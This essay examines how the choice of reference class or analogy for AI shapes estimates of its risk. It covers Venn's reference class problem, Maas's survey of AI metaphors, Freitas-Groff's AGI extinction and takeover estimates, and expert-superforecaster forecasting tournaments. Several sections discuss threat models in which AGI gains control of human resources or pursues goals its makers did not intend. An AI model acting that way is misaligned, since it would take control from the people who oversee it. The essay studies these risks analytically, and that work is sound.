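# How the choice of reference class for AI shapes policymakers' judgments of its risk

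## What is a reference class, and how does AI get put into one?

A reference class is a set of past cases by which people judge a new one. The US senator Josh Hawley was choosing between reference classes when he asked whether artificial intelligence would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, at a May 2023 hearing transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Lawmakers have to choose some reference class because the AI systems that worry them most, frontier models, have a short record of their own. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and they can write an essay, a working program or a mathematical proof on request.

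The term "AI" also covers older, simpler software, such as autocorrect and the recommender systems that rank posts, videos or products based on a user's past behavior. *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, a Senate Commerce Committee release, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that AI "is not new" and that people already encounter it in shopping recommendations and corrected text messages. Later, as the committee's chairman, Cruz called AI "even more transformative than the internet", according to the committee's *We Must Do Both*. Both remarks are defensible, since the term applies to both autocorrect and frontier models. But a listener who took autocorrect as the typical case would judge the risk to be much lower than one who compared AI to the internet.

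People tend to confuse three questions about such comparisons: what they imply about risk, whether they persuade anyone who hears them, and whether they fit AI. A comparison can persuade a whole committee without fitting well, and vice versa.

### The inside view and the outside view

In a 2023 interview quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained reference classes with a story about his own misjudgment. About fifty years earlier, he and a group at the Hebrew University were writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. He asked everyone to write down privately how long they thought it would take to submit the finished book to the Ministry of Education. All the estimates were between one and a half and two and a half years.

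One member of the group was an expert on curricula, so Kahneman asked him how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could recall none that had finished in less than about seven years. He rated this team slightly below average.

The slips of paper recorded the *inside view*, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case itself, such as the work done so far, the pace and the people. The expert's later answer gave the *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. The 40% is a *base rate*, or how often an outcome occurred in a reference class. The expert already knew the history when he wrote down his own optimistic guess, but he didn't consult it until somebody asked, and Kahneman continued with the book even after hearing his answer.

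A forecaster can combine the two views by starting at 40% and then adjusting for what is particular to the team. Here the adjustment is upwards, because the team was slightly worse than most. But nearly everyone thinks their own project is special, and that belief can bias the adjustment. Frontier models may really be special, so one can't dismiss the inside view as vanity.

The class was fairly obvious for the textbook. Kahneman remarked that a film's class could be the director's earlier films or other films in the genre, and he did not think there was a single right answer. He advised comparing the statistics of several classes. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

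### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long worried that the same case can belong to several classes with different rates. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn imagined a thirty-year-old man called John Smith and asked whether he would live another year. Of men aged thirty, perhaps 98 in 100 survive the year. Smith also lives in India, where Venn supposed that 90 in 100 residents survive, and he has cancer, for which Venn put the figure at 20 in 100. The figures were only illustrative, but all three can be true at once. Because Smith belongs to all three classes, he has no single survival rate until somebody decides which class to use.

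When one class sits inside another, as thirty-year-old men sit inside the class of all men, the narrower class usually serves better because it resembles the individual more closely. In the twentieth century, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach made it a rule that forecasters should use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. He justified this with arithmetic. Suppose an outcome occurs in half of all cases, so always betting on it is right 50% of the time. If the cases can be split into two equal groups, with the outcome occurring in a quarter of one and three quarters of the other, then betting against it in the first group and for it in the second is right 75% of the time. Forecasters can ignore a division that leaves the frequency unchanged, such as sorting patients by the first letter of their surname, because it doesn't improve their accuracy.

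But each detail added to narrow the class leaves fewer past cases to count, until only the individual remains. The rule also doesn't help when neither class contains the other. Venn's example was a stay in Madeira, which he supposed would harm nine in ten Englishmen and help nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Most people would say that the state of a tubercular Englishman's lungs matters more than his birthplace, and Venn agreed that this would be the practical choice. He also pointed out that it relies on knowledge of causes that neither set of figures contains, so the outside view here depends on the inside view to choose its reference class.

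AI is much more like the Englishman in Madeira than like Kahneman's textbook. Frontier models are commercial software, a technology with uses in nearly every trade, a possible aid to weapons-making and, if development continues, perhaps a set of agents that outperform people at most tasks. None of these classes falls neatly within another, and there is no history to count for things that belong to all four. When Senator Dick Durbin asked at the same hearing whether AI is a quantitative or a qualitative change in technology, he was in effect asking whether the familiar classes apply at all. Forecasters call the resulting arguments, in which each side answers the other with its preferred class, "reference class tennis."

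Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, explains in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023) why using all the relevant evidence doesn't remove the problem of choosing a reference class. To know which facts about a person bear on how long he will live, one already needs probabilities, which the class was meant to supply. Hájek has also argued that the problem extends well beyond the theory that probabilities are frequencies, and that a probability is always conditional on some description. On his account, this resolves part of the puzzle, because "the chance that Smith dies" is incomplete without a description of Smith. But a person who must act still has to decide which description to use. By the same reasoning, a figure for the risk from AI is incomplete until its author says which class AI has been put in.

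Insurers can live with the reference class problem more easily than policymakers can. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for anyone making predictions about a great many individuals at once. Those tools cannot solve it for a single individual, and a government deciding what to do about frontier models is much closer to that case.

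Venn noticed one more difficulty, using the example of an insurer selling cover for Madeira. Once the tables became public, tubercular Englishmen would start to sign up as tubercular instead of as English because the premium was lower, and the mix of customers behind both tables would change. Publishing a forecast can therefore make it inaccurate. Similarly, a past technology may have a low accident rate partly because inspectors expected accidents, and a government that treats the low rate as a reason to do without inspectors removes part of what kept it low.

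### Class, analogy and frame

So far, "comparison" has meant placing AI in a class whose outcomes someone could count. But people who say that AI is like something else are often drawing an analogy or framing the issue instead. A reference class gives the frequency of an outcome among its members. With an analogy, people infer that AI probably has a property because the other thing has it. A frame emphasizes some considerations over others and doesn't require any claim of likeness. "AI is the new electricity" could be used in any of these three ways.

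Comparing AI to electricity can place it in the reference class of general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and change it over decades. One can then ask how many of these technologies raised output, how long that took, and how many ended in catastrophe. Electricity alone isn't enough to answer these questions, because a single case gives no useful frequency. The speaker would have to name the other members of the class (the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, the computer) and say which outcome to count, which speakers seldom do.

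An analogy between AI and electricity attributes particular features to AI. Electricity reaches every trade, comes through a network run by a few firms, and is dangerous in a badly wired house but tolerable in a well-wired one. Each of these is a separate claim about AI, and each could be false even if the others are true. The claim about wiring is the weakest, and I guess most engineers would agree, since electric current does not plan how to complete a task.

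Used as a frame, the phrase only directs attention. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists what the phrase emphasises to policymakers: use across all sectors, increasing returns to scale, shifts in the value of capital relative to labour, and inequality. A minister who has just heard it will probably think about growth and access before sabotage, although she has learned no new facts.

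Reference classes, analogies and frames are open to different objections. A critic can argue that a reference class is miscounted or that AI doesn't belong in it, and that an analogy fails because the feature doesn't carry over to AI. A frame is harder to refute because it can be partial without being false. Maas writes that a metaphor or analogy cannot, in some sense, be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right about frames but too generous to analogies that people use to predict something, and it doesn't apply to base rates, which are wrong if somebody has miscounted.

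### Fifty-five comparisons

Maas collected 55 such terms from expert, policy and public debate and sorted them by the aspect of AI that each picks out. The collection is useful for thinking about risk because nearly every term comes with a note on what it leads a policymaker to focus on.

Some terms describe the *essence* of AI, or what it is. Calling AI a field of science gives people a reason to favour open publication over secrecy. Calling it an IT product suggests business as usual and ordinary product-safety rules. The term "black box" draws attention to opacity and loss of control, though Maas adds that it can also hide the human decisions behind a system and make the system look impossible to change.

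Terms for the *operation* of AI describe how it works, and they lead to sharply conflicting estimates of risk. Critics who call a language model "autocomplete on steroids" or a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that strings words together by probability, without understanding) direct attention to bias, mimicry and fundamental limits. Such limits would also limit the worst a system could do. Those who call it an agent raise the questions an employer has about an employee: what incentives it responds to, whether it will do what whoever it acts for wants, and what happens when many agents interact.

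The *relation* theme is about how people relate to AI. People owe a tool nothing, and it raises only questions of reliability. An animal can act by itself without full competence, which raises questions of liability and possibly of protection from abuse. The standard technical term "frontier model" also carries a comparison of this kind, since "frontier" suggests novelty, danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild territory with little oversight.

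Maas's *function* category, which covers what AI is for, includes electricity, the replacement of human labour, and the critical strategic asset, for which the model is nuclear weapons. The strategic asset comparison leads policymakers to think about proliferation and arms races between states. Terms for *impact* cover unintended effects, such as AI as a pollutant of the information people read, or as an "algorithmic black swan", a source of rare and severe harms that markets are unlikely to guard against by themselves.

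The list of 55 includes terms that are hardly comparisons. "Labour substitute" and "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk" state an effect outright, and the second states the conclusion that a reference class is supposed to help somebody reach. Only a minority of the 55, such as nuclear weapons or consumer products, refer to a set of past cases with outcomes one could tally. The rest work as analogies or frames. The list also doesn't measure how common each term is or how many people it persuades.

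Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes a later scale by Oster, McCaleb and Mishra that sorts the same material by how much agency each metaphor attributes to the machine, from tool through system, organism and human to superhuman and mythical. This order may be more useful for understanding judgments of risk, because the stakes seem to rise with agency. It also matters for blame. The overview cites Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, who studied metaphors in radiology and argued that "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the doctor, while "tool" leaves it with the doctor.

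### Where a comparison enters policy

Comparisons can influence a technology long before legislators vote on it. Maas distinguishes five stages where this can happen, and the earliest is innovation, when engineers and investors decide what to build. In the early 2000s, describing the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped, on one account, to keep engineers and money in the field after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The reverse happened in the Soviet Union, where Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison of man to machine. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

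The *study of impacts* comes next. The similarity between computer code and legal text seems to have drawn lawyers into research on software, and they asked about its social meaning as well as its technical side. The risks people find in a technology depend a lot on who studies it.

Comparisons then help to set the agenda, the list of problems that officials think deserve their time. Campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines won support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". The definition of AI that a government adopts also determines which statistics it uses to judge which country is ahead.

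Once policymakers take up an issue, comparisons shape how they handle it, especially which remedies they consider. Early debates on nanotechnology, for example, compared it to asbestos and genetically modified crops. If officials treat AI systems as products, product-safety law seems the natural remedy, but it may do nothing about dangers that arise during development. Proposals for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN also assume a view of what kind of thing AI is.

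The last stage is *legislation and the courts*, where a comparison can gain legal force. American law shields online services from liability for what their users post. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection, but if they regard its answers as the company's own content, the maker may be liable for any falsehoods in them. In copyright disputes, each side uses the comparison that helps its case. Plaintiffs have called image generators "sophisticated collage tools", while their opponents liken them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy.

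That habit makes the historical cases hard to interpret. Social media firms insisted that they were "technology companies" and resisted the name "media companies", which carried heavier legal duties, so at least in this case the interest probably came before the label. Much of Maas's evidence for the earlier stages consists of scholars' accounts of single episodes, which nobody can rerun with a different metaphor. The accounts make it plausible that metaphors had influence, and close to certain in law, where a category decides which rules apply. It is much less clear how much the wording influenced the engineers or the agenda-setters.

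A legislator who avoids metaphor still places AI in a reference class by defining it. Krafft and colleagues, whose work Maas cites, found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by its likeness to human performance, which may turn policymakers' attention towards future threats. A definition can also become outdated once it is in a statute. In the 1990s, US export controls set a threshold for "high-performance computers" that didn't account for computers getting much faster.

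## How much does the risk estimate change with the reference class?

The estimate can change more than a thousandfold. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work people do, and do it better. He estimated how often each class had ended in extinction. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, his estimate of the chance that AGI wipes out humanity by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this.

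He used six reference classes. One of them, governments and companies, served only to estimate how much of the world's resources an AGI might come to control. The table gives rounded figures for the other five over a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Lowest | Highest | Average, using his weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
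| Known extinction threats | Estimated chance that everyone dies | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance of extinction from a threatening invention, given that none has caused one so far | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that AI kills eight billion people | 0 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect, or chance that a defect kills the user | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

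The highest figure for AI systems to date, about 0.5% over fifty years, is a correction based on Freitas-Groff's highest yearly rate. The 0.104% he printed is his ten-year number.

### What the figures measure

The five figures in the last column measure different things. Most product defects don't kill anyone, let alone cause an extinction. The 58.5% is the share of car models recalled within fifty years, while the smallest figure is a rough chance of dying from recalled meat. Recall rates also rise when a society cares more about safety, so a closely regulated industry can look more dangerous than a loosely regulated one. Freitas-Groff thought this class was nearly the least informative of the six.

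The only class he ranked lower was AI systems to date. When he wrote, the public database of AI incidents held at most a few dozen cases, and more plausibly fewer than ten, in which an AI system had killed anyone. Estimating the chance of eight billion deaths from these cases requires fitting a curve to them and extrapolating far beyond the data. A normal distribution gives a chance of zero, and a Pareto distribution, which allows for much more extreme events, gives up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit. A listener who hears "AI" and thinks of autocorrect is using something like this class. The resulting estimate is low mainly because it is based on the assumption that future systems will resemble present ones.

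The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and nuclear war. The highest figure in the row comes from accumulating, over fifty years, a chance of about 1 in 90,000 a year that bioterrorists kill everyone. Freitas-Groff included this class because the case for extinction by AGI rests mostly on argument, which makes other things that people argue could end humanity a natural benchmark. He expected the class to underestimate the risk from AGI, because an AGI with goals might seek out survivors and an asteroid doesn't. If AGI is a single dangerous event instead of a hazard spread over the years, the comparable figure is the risk per event, which averages 0.12%, more than twenty times the fifty-year average.

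The species row depends almost entirely on one species, humans. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals), and 67% of genera, died out shortly after people reached them. Freitas-Groff knew of no other newly evolved species that had caused widespread extinctions, so he also tried broader reference classes. If the class is "great apes", which has eight species, seven of which have caused no extinctions, the rate falls from 50% to about 6%. If the class is "primates", with some 450 species, it falls to about 0.1%. Each version uses the same facts about megafauna and changes only which animals count as intelligent newcomers.

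The species figures also needed an assumption about how fast an AGI would act, because humans took thousands of years to drive other species extinct. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to an AGI that acts at the pace of a biological species, which would cause roughly no extinctions in fifty years. He gave the other half to an AGI whose pace depends on how much computation it performs, which could go through the equivalent of human history in that time.

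### Seven inventions or eighty

The inventions row shows most clearly how a count becomes a risk estimate. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction. No invention has done so yet, so dividing the number of extinctions by the number of inventions gives a risk of exactly zero, but the record is far too short to justify that estimate. Forecasters usually start instead with a prior, a spread of belief over the possible values of *p*, and then update it on the record.

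Freitas-Groff used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard choice for someone who wants to assume little. In a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, the density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), and the mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*). One can think of *a* and *b* as the numbers of catastrophes and safe cases already observed, so a forecaster with this prior starts as if she had seen half a catastrophe and half a safe case.

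The chance of seeing *n* safe inventions in a row is (1−*p*)^*n*. Multiplying the prior by that chance only adds *n* to the exponent of (1−*p*), so the updated distribution is Beta(0.5, *n*+0.5), which has a mean of 0.5/(*n*+1).

The formula gives a risk of 50% with no past inventions, 6.25% after seven safe ones, and 0.6% after eighty. The last two figures are close to the ends of Freitas-Groff's own range. His results imply that he got roughly eighty inventions when he counted every past invention that could have inspired a story about extinction, and about seven when he worked backwards from the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks. When he grouped the past inventions into distinct categories, he got about nine, for a risk of 5%.

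The same history therefore gives risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten. A forecaster who counts the atom bomb and the hydrogen bomb as two inventions will get a lower risk from AI than one who counts them as one, though that choice seems to have little to do with how dangerous AI is. The choice of prior matters less. A Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely, gives 1/(*n*+2), or about 11% for seven inventions and 1.2% for eighty, roughly double the earlier figures.

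Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the risk per invention could be before a clean record became really surprising, meaning it had less than a 1% chance, by solving (1−*p*)^*n* = 0.01. Seven safe inventions are compatible with a risk of up to 48% per invention, and eighty with up to about 6%, so technology's good record is reassuring only if one counts many inventions.

He thought the Beta figures were probably too high, because they start from even odds and ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that people have survived. The figures are also biased downward, because nobody would be around to count if an invention had killed everyone, so the tally of extinctions had to be zero. Freitas-Groff raised this problem for natural risks, and it seems to apply at least as well to inventions.

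All of this assumes that AI belongs among past inventions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that argues against stringent AI regulation, acknowledges how much depends on this assumption. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) says that if AI really is a technology like none before, two centuries of progress without widespread job losses or social instability are "much less reassuring". The foundation argues that AI is not so different, but someone who disagrees can accept every historical fact it cites and still not be reassured.

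### Averaging across the classes

A forecaster can average the classes instead of picking one. She weights each class by how much she trusts it as a guide, with the weights adding up to 100%, then multiplies each class's rate by its weight and adds up the results. The weights in the table below are invented. The middle column uses the averages from Freitas-Groff's five classes. The right-hand column is the same except that it replaces the species average of 6.7% with the 50% he found for megafauna species and human beings alone.

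| Invented weights | Total with species at 6.7% | Total with species at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each class | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| 60% on newly dominant species, 10% on each of the others | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| 60% on known extinction threats, 10% on each of the others | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| 60% on AI systems to date, 10% on each of the others | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Moving the emphasis from known threats to new species more than triples the total in the middle column. Changing the definition of "new species" has a bigger effect, and the two changes together raise the estimate from 1.3% to 30.6%.

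In the lower rows on the right, the species class gets only 10% of the weight but still supplies 5 of the 5.6 or 5.7 percentage points of estimated risk. A minister who finds the comparison with a new species 90% unconvincing would therefore get most of her risk estimate from it. To keep its contribution below a tenth of a percentage point, she would have to give it less than 0.2% of the weight.

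The model also makes it easy to mistake the rate of product defects for a risk of extinction. With equal weights, product defects add nearly half a percentage point to the total, though the defects that lead to car recalls have never come close to ending humanity. A sound estimate would first multiply the defect rate by the chance that a defect in an AGI kills everyone, and most of the argument is about that chance.

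Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to newly dominant species, then to known threats, and much less to the other classes. The ordinary weighted average of the risk estimates over fifty years was 3.75%. He also calculated a geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so a very small estimate lowers the result sharply. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%. His geometric mean of the same risk estimates was 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the ordinary average.

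The ordinary average makes sense if one of the classes is the right guide and the forecaster doesn't know which. The geometric mean better suits pooling forecasts from several people who each know something different. Reference classes look more like the first situation, which favours the ordinary average, the higher of the two numbers. Freitas-Groff reported both and left readers to choose.

He called the work rough and non-academic, warned that it was full of subjective judgments, and invited people to copy his spreadsheet and try their own weights. He also pointed out that extinction is a narrow outcome, since a humanity that had permanently lost control of its future would not count as extinct. The averages for the share of human resources that AGI might come to control were 16% to 26%, far higher than the averages for extinction. He concluded that the classes offer a reason for concern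 that doesn't rest on speculation, but that most of them don't support better-than-even odds of doom.

### Forecasters who start in different places

Experienced forecasters also give very different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it had 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was meant to bring everyone to roughly the same good answers.

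The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. On AI, the two groups' estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten, as Julian Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

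*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in April and May 2023, looked for the reason. It recruited eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement.

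Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the gap to different starting points. The sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. These starting points are rival reference classes. In terms of the weighted average above, a forecaster reaches 20% by putting 40% of the weight on a class with a 50% rate and the rest on classes with rates near zero. A forecaster at 0.12% can be giving that first class at most about a quarter of one percent of the weight. Nobody in the study is known to have done this calculation, but it gives a sense of how far apart the two groups were.

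Reference classes were only part of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI exceeding people at nearly all economically relevant mental work would exist by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halved population or very low well-being, the medians were close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of the gap concerned speed, since the sceptics expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future around 2450 and the worried group expected it around 2045. The worried group also gave more credit to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics tended to distrust for making predictions.

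The researchers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the estimates of 20% and 0.12% don't represent experts and superforecasters in general. The account of participants' starting points is also the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote and said. The researchers did not randomly assign reference classes to participants to test the effect on their estimates.

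The institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

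Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a simple rule that assumed no change beat the individual forecasters. We would expect this if "the world changes slowly" is a good reference class for most things but a poor one for AI benchmarks. That wouldn't imply it is also a poor one for extinction. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose 2100 forecasts to trust.

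The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. Participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, so the tournament figures predate most of what people now know about frontier models. The institute has since started a recurring AI survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its fifth wave on 23 February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

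### Reference class tennis

If a sceptic can compare AI to "known extinction threats" and a worrier can compare it to "newly dominant species", choosing a reference class may only move the argument from how risky AI is to which class it belongs in. Critics call this reference class tennis. *The Outside View isn't magic* compares it to politics, where people claim every good thing for their own side and assign every bad one to the opposition.

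*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, gives a good example of a dispute over reference classes. The essay guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would place AI among supposedly revolutionary technologies that have not yet attracted much investment, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, would compare it to a much faster version of the evolution of intelligence. AI companies have since raised so much money that AI no longer fits the class the essay assigned to Hanson. As in Venn's Madeira case, forecasters choose the class based on their view of how the world works. The essay advises consulting several such views, and its author adds in a later comment that one should work out what each contributes instead of just averaging them.

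Freitas-Groff found the charge informative but not very damaging. He admitted that there are many classes to choose from, but some are more plausible than others, and their spread gives an idea of the reasonable range. Comparing them also shows what a person has to believe to reach a given estimate. Among his classes, only the human record with megafauna gives an extinction rate well into the double digits, so anyone whose estimate is that high needs to explain why AI resembles humans and not the other seven great apes.

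*The Outside View isn't magic* instead proposes explaining the phenomenon well enough that no reference class is needed. Its example is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A minister who rewards schools for higher test scores doesn't have to settle which past reforms were similar. Once she sees that schools can raise scores without teaching children any more, she can predict the failure directly, and she can also predict when it won't occur. For example, nobody falsifies a shoe factory's accounts to shift national GDP, because one factory is too small to gain from it. For AI, a comparable explanation would have to cover when very capable systems come to pursue goals that their makers didn't intend, and no current account is good enough to settle the argument.

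### Should forecasters drop the term "outside view"?

Psychologists had good evidence for forecasts that start from base rates, an approach called the "outside view." In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people around him were also using the term for extending a trend line, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he heard involved a reference class at all. The other methods gained credibility from evidence that didn't apply to them.

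Kokotajlo accepted the use of reference classes, and he agreed that even suspicion of weird ideas has its place. He wanted people to say which kind of reasoning they were using, so that listeners could judge it. Saying "on the outside view, extinction from AI is very unlikely" can make a hunch that the idea is too strange to be true sound like a statistic.

Yudkowsky replied that people would just start calling their hunches "reference class forecasting". He proposed a stricter test, under which the speaker is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. In the experiments that made the outside view famous, he said, people predicted things like how late they would buy this year's Christmas presents from how late they had been in other years. Another commenter answered that analogy and reference class forecasting differ only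 in degree, since even assuming that this year will resemble the last ten is a judgment.

Most of the classes in Freitas-Groff's table would fail Yudkowsky's test, because AGI probably differs more from a recalled car or an asteroid than those differ from others of their kind. They would count as analogies with numbers attached, which Freitas-Groff half concedes when he writes of "reference classes or at least analogies". Earlier inventions come closest to passing, but partly because they vary so much that almost anything could be included. A forecaster can't learn much from a class that loose.

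Others defended the term. One objector hadn't found it confusing in practice, since people usually said which trend or which experts they meant. He suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because there is never just one. He also thought that intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases, and that people who gave up bad outside views might replace them with worse inside views. Kokotajlo answered that the evidence of neglect concerns reference classes, and that nobody had shown the other habits the term covers to be underrated. His position seems right, at least for policy debate, because an official who hears that "history" makes AI risk low can ask which cases and how many, but she can't ask that about somebody's sense that the idea is odd.

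### Newer estimates

Nobody seems to have repeated Freitas-Groff's exercise with evidence from 2025 or 2026. Recent work mostly collects opinions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating a probability of AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says there are no historical precedents or close analogies, and reports expert guesses from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). On the prediction site Metaculus, the average estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 points.

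The closest recent study is Kauk's November 2026 paper, which put a survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 human AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have already published. An official who asks a chatbot to estimate the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

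*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single number is the right thing to ask for. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others you haven't seen. You can be confident of a star on only 1 roll in 6, but the chance could be as high as 4 in 6. The gap between those figures comes from ignorance, not from the randomness of the roll, and CSET argues that ignorance is also the main kind of uncertainty about AI. It recommends methods that report both bounds. With Freitas-Groff's classes, that would mean telling an official about the 1 in 10,000 and the 1 in 6, and which comparison leads to each, before mentioning 3.75%.

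## By what mental steps does a comparison change a judgment of risk?

Few officials will weight reference classes in a spreadsheet, as Freitas-Groff did. They hear AI compared to something else, and their sense of the danger shifts before anyone has counted cases. Psychologists have described at least four ways this can happen, and several can operate at once. The distinction matters because a listener who has picked up a false belief about causes needs a different answer from one who merely feels calmer.

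### Carrying relations across

In 1983 the American psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by *structure mapping*. They match the parts of a familiar thing (the source) to the parts of a new thing (the target), then assume that relations among the source's parts also hold among the target's. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system infers that the nucleus attracts the electrons and is more massive than they are, and that the electrons go around it. She doesn't infer that the nucleus is hot and yellow, because heat and colour are attributes of a single object, not relations between objects.

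Gentner added that people prefer connected relations, especially causes and effects, over isolated ones. The attraction and the difference in mass explain the orbits, so people carry all three over together. This makes analogies useful but also potentially misleading, since a listener may accept all the relations after checking only one.

Electric circuits are a good example because the right answers are known. Gentner found that people reasoned differently about current depending on whether they pictured flowing water or a moving crowd, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) note in *Metaphors We Think With*. People who picture water tend to see two resistors side by side as two obstacles, so they expect less current. People who picture a crowd see two gates, which let more people through than one, so they correctly expect more current. The water picture works better for batteries, because stacking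 one tank on top of another raises the pressure. Both pictures are useful, but a person using either has no warning of where it will fail.

Arguments about whether to publish AI research and models can borrow an assumption from computer security in a similar way. Disclosing a software flaw has usually helped defenders, because the software's maker can then patch it. People who defend open publication in AI on the same grounds assume that disclosure will again lead to a patch, and so to greater safety. The listener checks that AI models have flaws, which is true, and accepts without checking that those flaws can be patched. But Maas points out in a survey for the Institute for Law & AI that some AI capabilities exploit weaknesses in society instead of in software, and that these can be very costly or impossible to patch.

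People may stop noticing a comparison once they have used it for long enough. Brian Bowdle and Gentner suggested that we work through a new metaphor as an analogy, and that repeated exposure leaves a stored pattern we can use without repeating that work. Few people who say "neural network" are still comparing anything with a brain. The criminologist George Kelling thought such a habit had done harm in one American case, in which a serial rapist attacked eleven girls over fifteen months. To set traps for him, the police withheld information that could have protected some of the girls. Kelling blamed the idea of police work as a hunt, and wrote that the girls were victims "not only of a rapist, but of a metaphor". The detectives could have had other reasons for secrecy.

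### Judging by what comes to mind

A comparison can also change a risk estimate without transferring any relation from one thing to the other. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two shortcuts that people use instead of frequencies. With *availability*, people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. With *representativeness*, they judge how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the second shortcut with Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. Most people think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, although there are far more farmers.

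Availability, or how easily examples come to mind, can raise or lower a person's judgment of AI risk. Someone who hears the word "robot" may remember a film in which machines hunt people, while someone who hears "autocorrect" may remember many occasions when the worst result was a silly text message. Both memories are vivid, but neither provides relevant data on frontier models.

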